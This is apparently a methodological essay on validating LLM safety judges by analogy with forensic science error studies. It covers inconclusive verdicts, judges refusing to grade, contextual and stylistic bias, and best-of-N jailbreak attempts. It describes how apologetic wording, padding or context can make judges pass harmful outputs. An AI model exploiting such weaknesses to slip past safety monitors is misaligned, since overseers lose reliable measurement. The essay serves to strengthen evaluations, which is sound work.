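If the judge changes as well, evaluators can run the new version on a fixed set of outputs from the same field. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends adjusting the new scores only if they have all moved by about the same amount. If the ranking of the outputs has changed, evaluators should rescore the old results with the new judge. If the new judge can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones, they should not use it.

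A claim about a judge's error rates on future models must be based on a sample of models as well as a sample of outputs. Suppose the error rates stay within acceptable limits on all six models tested. The chance that they fall outside those limits on the next model could still be as high as 39%, by the same calculation as for a perfect score on six test items. That figure assumes the six models were drawn at random from the models the claim covers, but evaluators usually pick whichever models are available. Labelling another thousand outputs from the same six models would not lower the 39% figure.

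## How to count inconclusive, refused and missing verdicts

The rule for counting items that get neither a yes nor a no can change an error rate more than the errors do. Forensic examiners may answer "inconclusive" or skip an item, and a model-based judge may refuse to grade an output or send a reply that the evaluators' code cannot read.

### Three error rates from one study

In a 2014 Ames Laboratory firearms study, 218 examiners compared cartridge cases. For pairs from different guns, they gave 1,421 exclusions, 735 inconclusives and 22 false matches, according to the PCAST table that Cuellar (2025) reproduces in *The Neglected Error*.

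| Treatment of the 735 inconclusives | Calculation | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not errors, but kept in the total | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

Counting the inconclusives as errors raises the first rate by 34 percentage points, whereas doubling the number of false matches would raise it by one.

Examiners with a false positive rate of 1% may correctly exclude far fewer than 99% of different-source comparisons. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* that the Ames examiners correctly excluded only 65%.

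### The dispute over inconclusives

According to Khan and Carriquiry, almost all black-box studies treat inconclusives as correct answers, but some researchers who run such studies dispute this. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), who tested handwriting examiners, say in *Reply to Kukucka* that they count inconclusives neither as errors nor as correct. Collaborative Testing Services, which runs proficiency tests, counted inconclusives as errors until about 1998, and high error rates in firearms analysis seem to have contributed to the change.

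PCAST left inconclusive verdicts out of its error rates, and *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) argues for doing the same. Excluding them would raise the handwriting study's false positive rate from 3.1% (114 of 3,713) to 3.6% (114 of 3,166).

Dorfman and Valliant would treat inconclusives as potential errors until objective measurements can show which ones are justified, according to *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, a review of the dispute by NIST researchers Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024).

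Dror and Scurich propose counting an inconclusive verdict as an error only if the pair contains enough information for a decision, as determined by a panel of experts or the consensus of the examiners in the study. In a study of palm prints, when one examiner called a pair inconclusive, another examiner reached a decision on it 61% of the time, which is some evidence that many inconclusives are avoidable. But the panel can be wrong, and Guyll and colleagues object that this rule can count a correct exclusion as an error if the panel thought the pair was undecidable.

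Signal-detection theory separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how cautious they are. *How to make better forensic decisions* uses it to criticise the inconclusive option. An examiner who has to answer yes or no needs one cut-off for how similar two items must look for a yes. The inconclusive option adds a second cut-off, and the examiner gives no answer on the hard pairs between the two.

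Suppose similarity scores for pairs from different guns are normally distributed with a mean of 0, and scores for pairs from the same gun are normally distributed with a mean of 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the results for pairs from different guns.

| | One cut-off, at 1 | Two cut-offs, at 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False matches | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Inconclusives | none | 47.7% |
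| Correct exclusions | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| False matches among conclusive answers | 15.9% | 4.4% |

The examiner is no better at telling guns apart, but the false positive rate falls by a factor of seven. Excluding inconclusive answers corrects only a little of this fall. *A call for open science in forensics* makes the same criticism of the later study of 173 firearms examiners, in which well over 40% of the answers were inconclusive.

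In *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?*, Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019) use decision theory to defend inconclusive verdicts. For example, if a false match does 100 times as much harm as an inconclusive, an examiner should declare a match only when more than 99% sure. This justifies calling a particular pair inconclusive, but a court still needs to know how often examiners do so.

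Swofford and colleagues conclude that an inconclusive is neither correct nor incorrect, and that researchers should publish how often each of the three answers was given for same-source and different-source pairs. They give the example of two methods with error rates of 1% in each direction. One method gives an inconclusive for 10% of same-source pairs and 40% of different-source pairs, and the other does the reverse. An inconclusive therefore suggests different sources with the first method and the same source with the second, but the error rates cannot show this difference because they are identical.

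Real firearms examiners' results resemble those of the first method. Guyll and colleagues had 228 examiners make 1,811 comparisons, and the examiners answered "inconclusive" for 35.9% of different-source pairs but only 6.5% of same-source pairs. An inconclusive verdict is therefore modest evidence that the suspect's gun was not used, and Guyll and colleagues want prosecutors to disclose it to the defence.

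In their data, leaving out inconclusives also hides a difference between the two gun models in the study. Examiners identified almost every true match from both models if only conclusive answers are counted. Across all comparisons, they identified 99% of true matches from HiPoint pistols and 87% from Berettas, which leave fewer marks.

Examiners may answer "inconclusive" more often in a study than in casework. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021) reports that participants in the 173-examiner study complained that its limits kept them from following procedures, such as firing the gun again, that would have led to a definite answer. A commentary by Morrison (2025) cites a blind test in which examiners gave substantially more inconclusives when they realised that an item was a test.

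### The neglect of false exclusions

The dispute has mostly been about false matches. Cuellar reviewed 28 validity studies of firearms comparison and found that only about 45% reported both false positive and false negative rates. Even PCAST's table of firearms studies gives results only for pairs from different guns.

Courts have a reason to care more about false matches, but a false exclusion can also implicate an innocent person. Suppose only three guns could have fired a bullet. If an examiner wrongly excludes the gun that fired it and correctly excludes another, suspicion falls on the owner of the third, although nobody has declared a match.

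Inconclusives can also make false exclusions look rarer. According to Guyll and colleagues, some laboratories don't allow examiners to exclude a gun by its individual marks alone, so an examiner who would have excluded it must answer "inconclusive" instead. In a safety evaluation, a false exclusion corresponds to the judge passing a harmful output. An evaluator who publishes only a false positive rate therefore omits the error that makes a model look safer than it is.

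### Items that examiners leave blank

Examiners in black-box studies also skip items. Khan and Carriquiry estimate that the volunteers in the 173-examiner study left about 35% of their bullet comparisons blank across all stages. Ignoring the blanks does not bias the error rate if examiners are equally likely to skip pairs they would get right and pairs they would get wrong, but if they tend to skip the ones they would get wrong, the published rate is too low.

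Khan and Carriquiry looked for such a pattern in the palm-print study, which gave each examiner 75 comparisons. Of the 197 examiners they analysed, 49 left more than half of them blank. The study had linked four traits to higher error rates, and two of these were also linked to more blanks. Examiners with employers outside the United States made up 19.2% of the whole group but 28.6% of the 49, and examiners from unaccredited laboratories were also over-represented. The other two traits, not having completed formal training and not currently working as an examiner, were not linked to more blanks.

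This is weak evidence that error-prone examiners skip more items, because it concerns groups rather than individuals and chance alone would produce each of the two links about 3% to 5% of the time. In the data released from the 173-examiner study, all the false matches on bullets came from examiners who left nothing blank.

Missing answers could still have a large effect on the measured error rate. Khan and Carriquiry simulated a study in which 18% of items were left blank and examiners skipped 87% of the items they would have got wrong. The error rate was 0.7% on the answered items, the same as the published rate for bullets, but 3.6% on all items. They stress that the simulation does not match the pattern of blanks in the real study.

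In *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, Khan and Carriquiry (2023) tried to estimate the effect for palm prints. Their model gives each examiner an error rate, a chance of answering when they would be right, and a chance of answering when they would be wrong. It assumes that each of these follows a common distribution across examiners. The 226 examiners received 4,972 pairs of prints from different people, gave 2,560 answers, including inconclusives, and made 12 false matches.

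| Assumption about missing answers | Inconclusives count as correct | Inconclusives count as missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Unrelated to errors | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Possibly related to errors | 8.4% | 28.4% |

The bottom row depends heavily on the model, because nobody knows what the examiners would have answered. An overall rate of 8.4% implies that they would have declared a false match on about 17% of the pairs they didn't answer, compared with 0.5% of those they did. A rate of 28.4% implies that they would have done so on about 44% of the pairs without a definite answer, which is hard to believe of trained examiners because it is not much better than tossing a coin. Khan and Carriquiry could not fit the full version of this model without strong assumptions, and they expect that more information about the examiners and items would lower both estimates.

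Without assumptions about the missing answers, we can say only that the false-match rate for all 4,972 pairs is between 0.2%, if none of the missing answers would have been false matches, and 48.8%, if all of them would have been.

### Middle scores, unreadable replies and refusals

Judges' verdicts can also be inconclusive, refused or missing. Some judges can answer "unsure" or give a mid-scale score, which is close to an inconclusive verdict. The human labels in *UDHRBench* show how much the treatment of a middle category can change a result. Experts labelled 1,116 responses misaligned with human rights, 2,445 aligned and 794 partially aligned. The share of misaligned responses is 26% if the partially aligned ones count as acceptable, 31% if they are left out, and 44% if they count as violations.

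Forcing a judge to choose between two labels gives the evaluator a complete set of verdicts, but the choice of judge then largely determines the result for borderline cases. On 711 of the partially aligned responses, GPT-4o-mini chose "misaligned" 62% of the time, while Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, did so 9% of the time with the same prompt.

Unreadable replies are easier to prevent, since a structured format almost eliminated them in Ayyagari's study. Evaluators should still count any remaining unreadable replies separately, so that their code doesn't turn them into verdicts, as Yang and colleagues' code did.

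Refusals to grade are more worrying, because a judge may refuse precisely when an output is harmful. *UDHRBench* found this with Fanar, whose safety filter rejected many grading requests. The table shows Fanar's verdicts for the simplest prompt, with missing verdicts calculated from the published counts.

| Expert label | Passed | Flagged | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1,753 | 19 | 486 | 2,258 |
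| Misaligned | 278 | 128 | 692 | 1,098 |

Fanar gave no verdict on 63% of the misaligned responses and 22% of the aligned ones. It missed 68% of the misaligned responses it graded. Its miss rate over all the misaligned responses would be 25% if it had caught every one it refused to grade, and 88% if it had missed every one it refused.

The refusals also distort the headline flag rate. Experts labelled 32.7% of these responses misaligned. Fanar flagged 6.7% of the responses it graded. Its flag rate across all the responses is 4.4% if refusals count as passes and 39.5% if they count as flags.

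The researchers had already removed the partially aligned responses, so the remaining ones were not especially ambiguous. The benchmark's other three judges graded nearly all of them. With a more detailed prompt, Fanar missed 74% of the misaligned responses it graded. Adding four examples to that prompt reduced this to 55%, but Fanar still gave no verdict on 1,163 responses. Few such measurements exist, so it is unclear how often other judges refuse. Judges of weapons or malware outputs could well have the same problem, because their prompts contain the kind of text that safety filters are meant to block.

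### Tables, bounds and human raters

Evaluators should publish at least a three-way table. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 outputs, and the judge gives no verdict on 38 of them.

| Human label | Passed | Flagged | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 72 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 846 | 36 | 18 | 900 |

Anyone can use this table to calculate the error rates under any rule.

| Treatment of the 38 gaps | False negative rate | False positive rate |
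|---|---|---|
| Left out | 8/80 = 10.0% | 36/882 = 4.1% |
| Counted as passed | 28/100 = 28.0% | 36/900 = 4.0% |
| Counted as flagged | 8/100 = 8.0% | 54/900 = 6.0% |

Fewer than 4% of the outputs have no verdict, but the false negative rate ranges from 8% to 28% depending on how those outputs are counted. Evaluators also have to count them the same way in the error rates and the headline figure. If their code treats a refusal as a pass, the judge's false negative rate is 28%, and correcting the headline figure with the 10% rate, which excludes outputs without a verdict, would understate the harm.

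Bounds are useful for outputs that nobody has labelled. If the same judge flags 1,080 of 10,000 new outputs and gives no verdict on 380, the flagged rate is between 10.8% and 14.6%. A developer can ignore the gaps if its limit for the flagged rate is 15%, but not if it is 12%. Bounds are easy to compute and require no assumption about why the verdicts are missing. With as many gaps as Fanar left, however, they are too wide to be useful.

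Human raters can replace the bounds with an estimate. Reading all 380 outputs at two minutes each would take about 13 hours, while reading a random sample of 100 would take less than three and a half. If the raters found 53 of the 100 harmful, the estimate for all 380 would be about 201 harmful outputs, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 32. The gaps would then add 2.0 percentage points to the estimated share of harmful outputs, give or take 0.3. When planning samples for a new model, evaluators can treat the gaps as a third group alongside the flagged and passed outputs.

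Human labeling is the best option for refusals, because people can often decide cases that a filter blocked. Raters should not know that the judge refused, because a refusal suggests that the output is harmful. Human labels are less helpful when the judge gave a middle score, because people may disagree about the same outputs. Evaluators could also send outputs without a clear verdict to a second judge, which is cheaper, but they would need to measure its error rates on outputs that the first judge refused.

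## Whether irrelevant context changes verdicts

Telling human raters that a judge refused to grade an output could cause contextual bias, in which irrelevant information changes their answers. An error rate measured without telling raters about the refusal may then be wrong for verdicts they give after being told. Forensic psychologists have tested working examiners for contextual bias since the mid-2000s.

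### Examiners who judged their own earlier matches

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reports the best-known experiment, which involved five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. For each expert, the experiment used a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the cases, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

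A colleague then gave each expert their old pair of prints and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid bombings. This implied that the prints came from different people, though the experts were also told to ignore the background. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point in the next year but did not know that this was the test. One expert declared a match again, three a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

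With only five experts, the 95% interval for the share who would change their decision runs from 28% to more than 99%. The experiment also had no control group of experts who re-examined their prints without the story, and examiners sometimes change their minds anyway. When Ulery and colleagues retested examiners after seven months, 9 of 265 correct matches became exclusions. At that rate, the chance of three or more exclusions in five is less than one in a thousand. The story therefore probably changed some verdicts, although harder prints and the longer gap could explain part of the result.

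Dror and Charlton used more ordinary hints in a second study, *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006). Six examiners each received eight pairs that they had judged before. In some cases, the researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. But the examiners in Ulery's retest changed 11% of their correct matches without any hint. Dror and Charlton's study had at most 48 judgements, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

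### A DNA mixture with and without the story

In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) used a sample from a gang rape case that contained DNA from several people. One attacker had named other men as part of a plea bargain, and state law required other evidence to support his testimony. The original analysts concluded that they could not exclude one of those men as a source of the DNA, which supported the testimony against him.

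Dror and Hampikian gave the same data, without the case background, to 17 analysts from one accredited laboratory. Twelve excluded the man, four called the result inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

This study is better evidence of disagreement among analysts than of contextual bias, although other researchers often cite it for the latter. The 17 analysts had the same information and followed the same guidelines, yet two of them picked at random would give different answers 47% of the time. Their answers can be compared with only one conclusion reached with knowledge of the case context, and an unusual analyst or different laboratory rules could have produced that conclusion. Dror and Hampikian say only that the context appears to have influenced the result.

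### What later studies found

According to CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project reviewed 29 studies of cognitive bias in 14 forensic disciplines in 2019. Eleven of the studies gave practitioners or trainees information about the suspect or the crime, and nine found that it influenced their conclusions. All four studies that told participants about an earlier decision also found an effect.

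These counts do not show how large the effects were, and they may overstate how often effects occur if researchers are less likely to publish null results. Curley, Munro and colleagues point out in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* that the review itself criticised many of the studies for small samples and misused statistical tests. None of the studies explained how participants were randomised.

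Context does not always push examiners in the direction it suggests. *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage* (Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim, 2009) divided 43 fingerprint experts into three groups and gave them all the same six comparisons. One group saw conclusions that supposedly came from an internationally recognised expert, another saw conclusions from an ordinary trained examiner, and the third saw none. Seeing someone else's conclusions made the experts more reluctant to declare a match. The 28 experts who saw them made 4 errors in 168 comparisons, or 2.4%.

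The main evidence against a large effect is *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues, 2024). Fingerprint examiners and students received a laboratory request form for a mock crime with full case details, no details, or only the relevant ones. Neither withholding the details nor redacting the irrelevant ones had a measurable effect on decisions. The usual concern about context may be exaggerated, but a mock crime may also influence examiners less than a real one. In September 2025, OSAC, a US forensic standards body, still listed the question as a research need in *Effects of contextual information during friction ridge examinations* (2025).

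Context can also change how similar two items seem without changing the final decision. Stewart and Kukucka had 149 members of the public compare a suspect's face with three candidates, each with a randomly assigned confidence score from a supposed computer search. On a scale from 1 to 7, similarity ratings averaged 4.21 for the candidate with the highest confidence score and 3.20 for the one with the lowest. Yet participants picked the two about equally often (34.5% and 33.6%). In a second task, participants most often picked whichever candidate had a randomly assigned history of similar crimes.

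A judge that gives scores from 0 to 1 could behave in the same way. If irrelevant context raises every score by 0.05, only the verdicts for outputs just below the threshold change.

### How context can move a threshold

Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, uses a signal-detection model to describe how context affects forensic examiners. Hearing that the suspect confessed may lower the similarity an examiner requires to declare a match, without making the examiner any better at comparing prints.

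Thompson fitted the model to the accuracy study by Ulery and colleagues. Perceived similarity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for prints from different fingers, and a mean of 3.52 and a standard deviation of 1.54 for prints from the same finger. The examiners' threshold for a match was 2.97. The rates below are calculated from those figures. The last column divides the second by the first to show how strong a declared match is as evidence.

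| Threshold for a match | Different-finger pairs matched | Same-finger pairs matched | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 0.15% | 64% | 430 |
| 2.75 | 0.30% | 69% | 230 |
| 2.50 | 0.62% | 75% | 120 |
| 2.00 | 2.3% | 84% | 37 |

(Thompson gives slightly higher ratios, about 500 for the first row and 39 for the last.) Lowering the threshold by less than a quarter of a standard deviation doubles the false matches but adds only five percentage points to the true ones. An examiner might not notice such a small change in the threshold.

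The same model applies to a judge that flags 4% of acceptable outputs and misses 10% of harmful ones. Suppose 2% of outputs are harmful and an irrelevant detail in the prompt moves the judge's threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation. The last column shows the share of harmful outputs that evaluators would estimate if they corrected the flagged rate using the error rates from before the shift.

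| Judge's threshold | False positive rate | False negative rate | Flagged | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 2.3% | 15.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| As tested | 4.0% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 2.0% |
| Stricter | 6.7% | 6.3% | 8.4% | 5.1% |

The judge distinguishes harmful outputs from acceptable ones equally well in all three rows, but the evaluators could conclude that the model is harmless or that it produces more than twice as much harm as it really does.

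Examiners in a study may also use a different threshold from the one they use in casework, because a mistake in a study harms nobody. Thompson cites this as a reason to doubt that black-box error rates apply to real cases. When the judge is a model, evaluators can avoid this problem by using exactly the same prompt for validation and for the real evaluation.

### Whether context can make verdicts more accurate

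Curley, Munro and colleagues argue that irrelevant context may sometimes prevent errors. If most suspects who confess are guilty, an examiner who leans towards a match after hearing of a confession will more often be right. A later experiment supports part of this argument. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people short videos of someone walking down a corridor and asked whether a face belonged to that person. When the face did belong to that person, being told that the faces matched made people more accurate, faster and more confident. The hint was correct in those trials, so this does not show that hints help on average.

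Thompson first answers that information is relevant to the comparison if it changes how likely the observed features would be, either if the prints share a source or if they do not. A curved surface is relevant because it can distort a print. A confession is irrelevant because it does not affect what the prints would look like in either case. Thompson had argued in an earlier reply, *Commentary on Curley et al. Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* (2020), that Curley and colleagues reached their conclusion because they lacked a clear definition of relevance.

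His second answer is that an examiner can become more accurate while making the court less accurate, because the court may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a jury starts with even odds of guilt, and a guilty person is ten times as likely to confess as an innocent one. If the jury thinks a fingerprint match has a likelihood ratio of 430, it will put the odds of guilt at 4,300 to 1. But if the confession led the examiner to lower the threshold to 2.00, the ratio is only 37 and the odds are 370 to 1. The jury would then underestimate the chance of innocence by a factor of more than ten.

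Thompson's own model partly supports the other side. In the model, a suspect is convicted if an eyewitness and a fingerprint examiner both identify them, and a false conviction counts as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. Lowering the examiner's match threshold from 3.00 to 2.00, with a matching reduction in the exclusion threshold, raises the share of guilty suspects convicted from 62% to 74% and the share of innocent suspects convicted from 1.6% to 6.3%. This change improves the overall result if 90% of suspects are guilty, but makes it much worse if only 10% are.

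Examiners usually cannot tell which situation they are in, because they hear about the other evidence from police and prosecutors. Thompson also argues that weighing that evidence is the court's job, and that an examiner who adjusts the threshold should at least say so. This seems right to me only where the court can see all the evidence separately, as it is supposed to at trial.

The argument against context is stronger for safety evaluations, which are meant to measure how often a model causes harm. Suppose models A and B each have 100 borderline outputs, and 10 of A's and 90 of B's are harmful. A judge that knows both models' reputations could pass all of A's borderline outputs, flag all of B's, and be right 90% of the time. If the next version of A has 50 harmful outputs among its 100, the judge will still pass all 100. Knowing the model's name made individual verdicts more accurate but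 kept the evaluation from detecting that A had become worse.

### What changes a judge's verdict

Much of the irrelevant detail that influences a model judge is in the output being judged, whereas in forensic experiments it comes from outside the evidence. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

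The 98% figure is the most extreme result, but it describes which content the judges preferred as safer, so it cannot be converted into a false positive or false negative rate for a judge that labels outputs one at a time. In *Know Thy Judge*, style changes raised the false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points. An increase of that size would take a judge that normally misses 10% of harmful outputs to 34%. If a model complied with 20% of harmful requests, the judge would then catch compliance on 13.2% of requests instead of 18%.

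Longer answers can also get better verdicts without adding information. In their 2023 study of MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each judged the padded answer better 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did 9% of the time. The order in which two answers appeared also affected verdicts. When the researchers swapped the answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude v1 in 24%.

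Those judges are now very old, but the same concerns appear in recent advice. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that guidance from Google lists length, order, formatting and favouritism towards related models among the known biases of judges. The article gives no effect sizes. Order probably matters less for judges of harm, which usually see one output at a time, than for judges that pick the better of two answers.

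A judge's favouritism towards its own outputs or those of related models is harder to measure than the effects of length or order. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own about 25% higher, but they thought the data were too limited to establish a bias. A judge may also pass more outputs from a related model because that model is safer, so evaluators need human labels to distinguish favouritism from a real difference in safety. Detecting a rise in the false negative rate from 10% for unrelated models to 18% for a related one would take about 290 harmful outputs from each group.

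It is less clear how much judges respond to labels outside the output, such as the tested model's name or a statement that the verdict will decide whether a company releases the model. Evaluators can test this by giving a judge the same outputs with two versions of the prompt that differ only in the label. They should not assume that telling the judge to ignore the label will work, since the experts in the Madrid experiment were given the same instruction.

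### What a judge needs to know

Thompson's definition of relevance needs a small change for judges of harm. Information is relevant if it could change the correct label for the same output. Under that test, the request is usually relevant. The reply "Yes, you can mix those two" is harmless if the user asked about paint and dangerous if they asked about bleach and ammonia. OpenAI Moderation flagged many refusals, possibly because it received only the response.

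| Information | Does the judge need it? |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Usually |
| Earlier messages in the conversation | If they change what the output means |
| The policy or a reference answer | Yes, if the label depends on it |
| The tested model's name or developer | No |
| Whether a defence was switched on | No |
| Another judge's verdict | No |
| What the verdict will be used for | No |

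Jailbreak prompts often surround a harmful request with a story or instructions that could also influence the judge. Evaluators can give the judge the plain request instead, but only if the surrounding text does not change what the output means. For example, if a jailbreak replaces the names of chemicals with code words, the judge needs to know what the code words mean to understand the output.

The intended use of a verdict can justify a stricter or more lenient threshold. Thompson argues that no threshold is neutral, so forensic scientists should set theirs together with legal professionals. Evaluators can likewise choose a threshold for each use and measure its error rates. If they only tell the judge that the stakes are high, the new threshold depends on how the judge responds, and nobody has tested it.

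### Blinding, staged disclosure and paired tests

Forensic examiners often receive irrelevant information that laboratories could withhold. *Do evidence submission forms expose latent print examiners to task-irrelevant information?* (2019) examined 97 forms that police use to send fingerprints to US laboratories, and found that 16.5% asked for information with a high potential for bias and no apparent relevance. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, cites a finding that fingerprint experts learn about the suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time. Evidence that blinding improves decisions is weaker, since Pena and colleagues found no effect.

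Blinding a judge is worth doing even if the benefit is uncertain, because evaluators only have to delete fields from the prompt. However, deleting a model's name does not hide its writing style, so a judge could still favour a related model. Evaluators could have another model rewrite every output in a uniform style, but the rewriting might remove the harmful part or add a mistake.

Staged disclosure is useful when the examiner needs information that could also bias them. In linear sequential unmasking, a fingerprint examiner first records the features of the print from the crime scene, then sees the suspect's print and documents any changes. This makes the examiner less likely to see features in a smudged print just because the suspect's print has them. The procedure is sensible, but OSAC's request for research to support recommendations on it suggests that its benefits are not yet well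 established.

For a judge, staging would be most useful when the prompt includes a description of the expected unsafe answer, as in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. That description might lead the judge to read the unsafe answer into a vague output. Evaluators could first ask the judge to list the instructions in the output, then provide that list and the description in a separate request. They can be sure that the description did not influence the list, which is difficult with a human examiner who has heard about the case. However, staging at least doubles the number of requests, and the list can still contain mistakes.

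Paired tests measure a bias rather than prevent it. Evaluators make two versions of each output that differ in one feature, such as an opening apology, and submit them to the judge separately. A test might use 200 harmful outputs.

| | Flagged with the apology | Passed with the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged without the apology | 172 | 14 |
| Passed without the apology | 2 | 12 |

The apology raises the false negative rate from 7% to 13%. A split as uneven as 14 to 2 among the changed verdicts would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. The same two error rates measured on separate sets of 200 outputs would be weaker evidence, because a difference that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

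Evaluators should repeat the test on acceptable outputs, since a feature that raises false negatives may also reduce false positives. If it does, that would suggest the feature shifted the judge's threshold, while a rise in both error rates would mean the judge had become worse at recognising harm. Evaluators also need to check that each edit left the content unchanged. Adding an apology is unlikely to change the content, but shortening an output might remove a dangerous step.

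Of the three methods, paired tests have the best evidence for judges, because researchers have used them to find the effects of padding and order. They can detect only the effects of features that someone thinks to vary, and they do not remove the bias. Evaluators can correct for order simply by running both orders and accepting a verdict only if the two agree. For apologies, they could measure error rates separately for outputs with and without one, because software can detect an apology without a label for whether the output is harmful.

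Google's guidance also recommends using several judges and having each one score a single criterion, so that good formatting does not affect the score for accuracy. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that combining judges reduced the influence of irrelevant wording but did not eliminate it. If all the judges are lenient towards apologies, a majority vote will be lenient too. Splitting up the criteria also changes the prompt, which Liao and colleagues found can alter how strictly a judge applies each rule. Evaluators therefore need to run the paired tests on the whole panel, with the prompts it will use.

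## Whether error rates hold when outputs are selected or shaped by a judge

Evaluators usually measure a judge's error rates on outputs chosen without regard to its verdicts. In many safety tests, the verdicts affect which outputs are counted or produced. A tester may send the same request thousands of times and count the attack as successful if the judge flags at least one output, or a developer may train a model to produce outputs that the judge passes. In both cases, errors that were rare in the validation study can largely determine the result.

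### One flag in a thousand tries

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of safe outputs. If an attack makes 1,000 independent tries at a request and the model refuses every time, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 = 63%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* notes that standard evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the audit, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which would raise the chance of a false success above 99.99%.

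The next table shows the effect on an attack success rate for a hypothetical set of 100 requests. The model complies one time in ten with each of 30 requests and never complies with the other 70, and the judge catches every harmful output.

| Tries per request | Requests with real compliance | Requests with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 19.5 | 20.3 |
| 100 | 30.0 | 36.7 |
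| 1,000 | 30.0 | 74.3 |

With ten tries, the reported rate is almost exactly right. By 100 tries, the attack has succeeded on every request it can, so all further reported successes are false. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in programming tasks, where a model kept trying until its code passed a set of tests. The model solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and code that passed on the remaining hard tasks was more likely to contain a bug the tests missed.

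For a judge that misses nothing, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of how models learn mathematics, gives the chance that an accepted output is a false positive. In terms of harm, the formula is

chance that a flag is false = (1 − a) × FPR / [a + (1 − a) × FPR],

where a is the share of tries on which the model really complies. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 1% of flags are false if the model complies one time in ten, half are false if it complies one time in 1,000, and 91% are false if it complies one time in 10,000. Attackers need the most tries against well-defended models, so those are also the models whose flags deserve the least trust.

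The 63% figure assumes that false flags are equally likely on every request. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs on a tenth of the requests and none on the rest, its average is still 0.1%, but 1,000 tries would produce a false success on only about 10% of the requests that the model always refuses. Evaluators therefore need to know both a judge's average false positive rate and how its false positives are spread across requests.

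### Requiring several flags

In the audit, a single flagged output from Best-of-N was weak evidence that the attack had ever worked. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged output independently has a 20% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful rises from 20% with one flagged output to 67% with five and 89% with ten.

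Flags on the same request are not independent. If the model always refuses a request, every flag is false, and collecting more won't help. An evaluator can instead compare the number of flags with the number expected by chance. A judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% will raise about one false flag in 1,000 tries, and five or more only 0.4% of the time. In 10,000 tries it will raise about ten, so five flags would not be evidence that the model complied.

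Requiring a minimum number of flags also hides rare but real failures. If the model complies on an average of two tries in 1,000, a five-flag rule would miss the failure about 80% of the time, although one working answer may be all an attacker needs. It's better for people to read the flagged outputs. In the example with 100 requests and 1,000 tries each, they would have to read about 100 outputs if they stopped at the first real success on each request. At two minutes per output, that would take a little over three hours.

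### Fingerprints from a database search

Forensic examiners face a similar problem when a suspect comes from a computer search. The FBI found Brandon Mayfield, the Oregon lawyer in the Madrid case, by searching a database of fingerprints from more than 47 million people. Suppose one finger in ten million looks enough like a smudged print to mislead an examiner. The chance that a suspect found some other way has such a finger is about one in a million. The database would contain about 47 such fingers, and the search would put them at the top of its list.

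*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, concluded that such a search, by design, turns up the prints "most likely to confuse an examiner". As many as ten features on Mayfield's finger resembled those of Daoud, the man who had actually left the print. Earlier reports of similar prints from different people had found no more than eight or nine.

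The resemblance then led to further mistakes. The first examiner charted 15 matching features, but five of them did not exist on Daoud's finger. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the examiner had probably read these into the blurred print after seeing Mayfield's. Ken Smith, who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated examiners' errors, said he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications, and all but one came from computer searches. This suggests that such searches carry a higher risk, but it is not an error rate because it leaves out how many correct identifications came from them.

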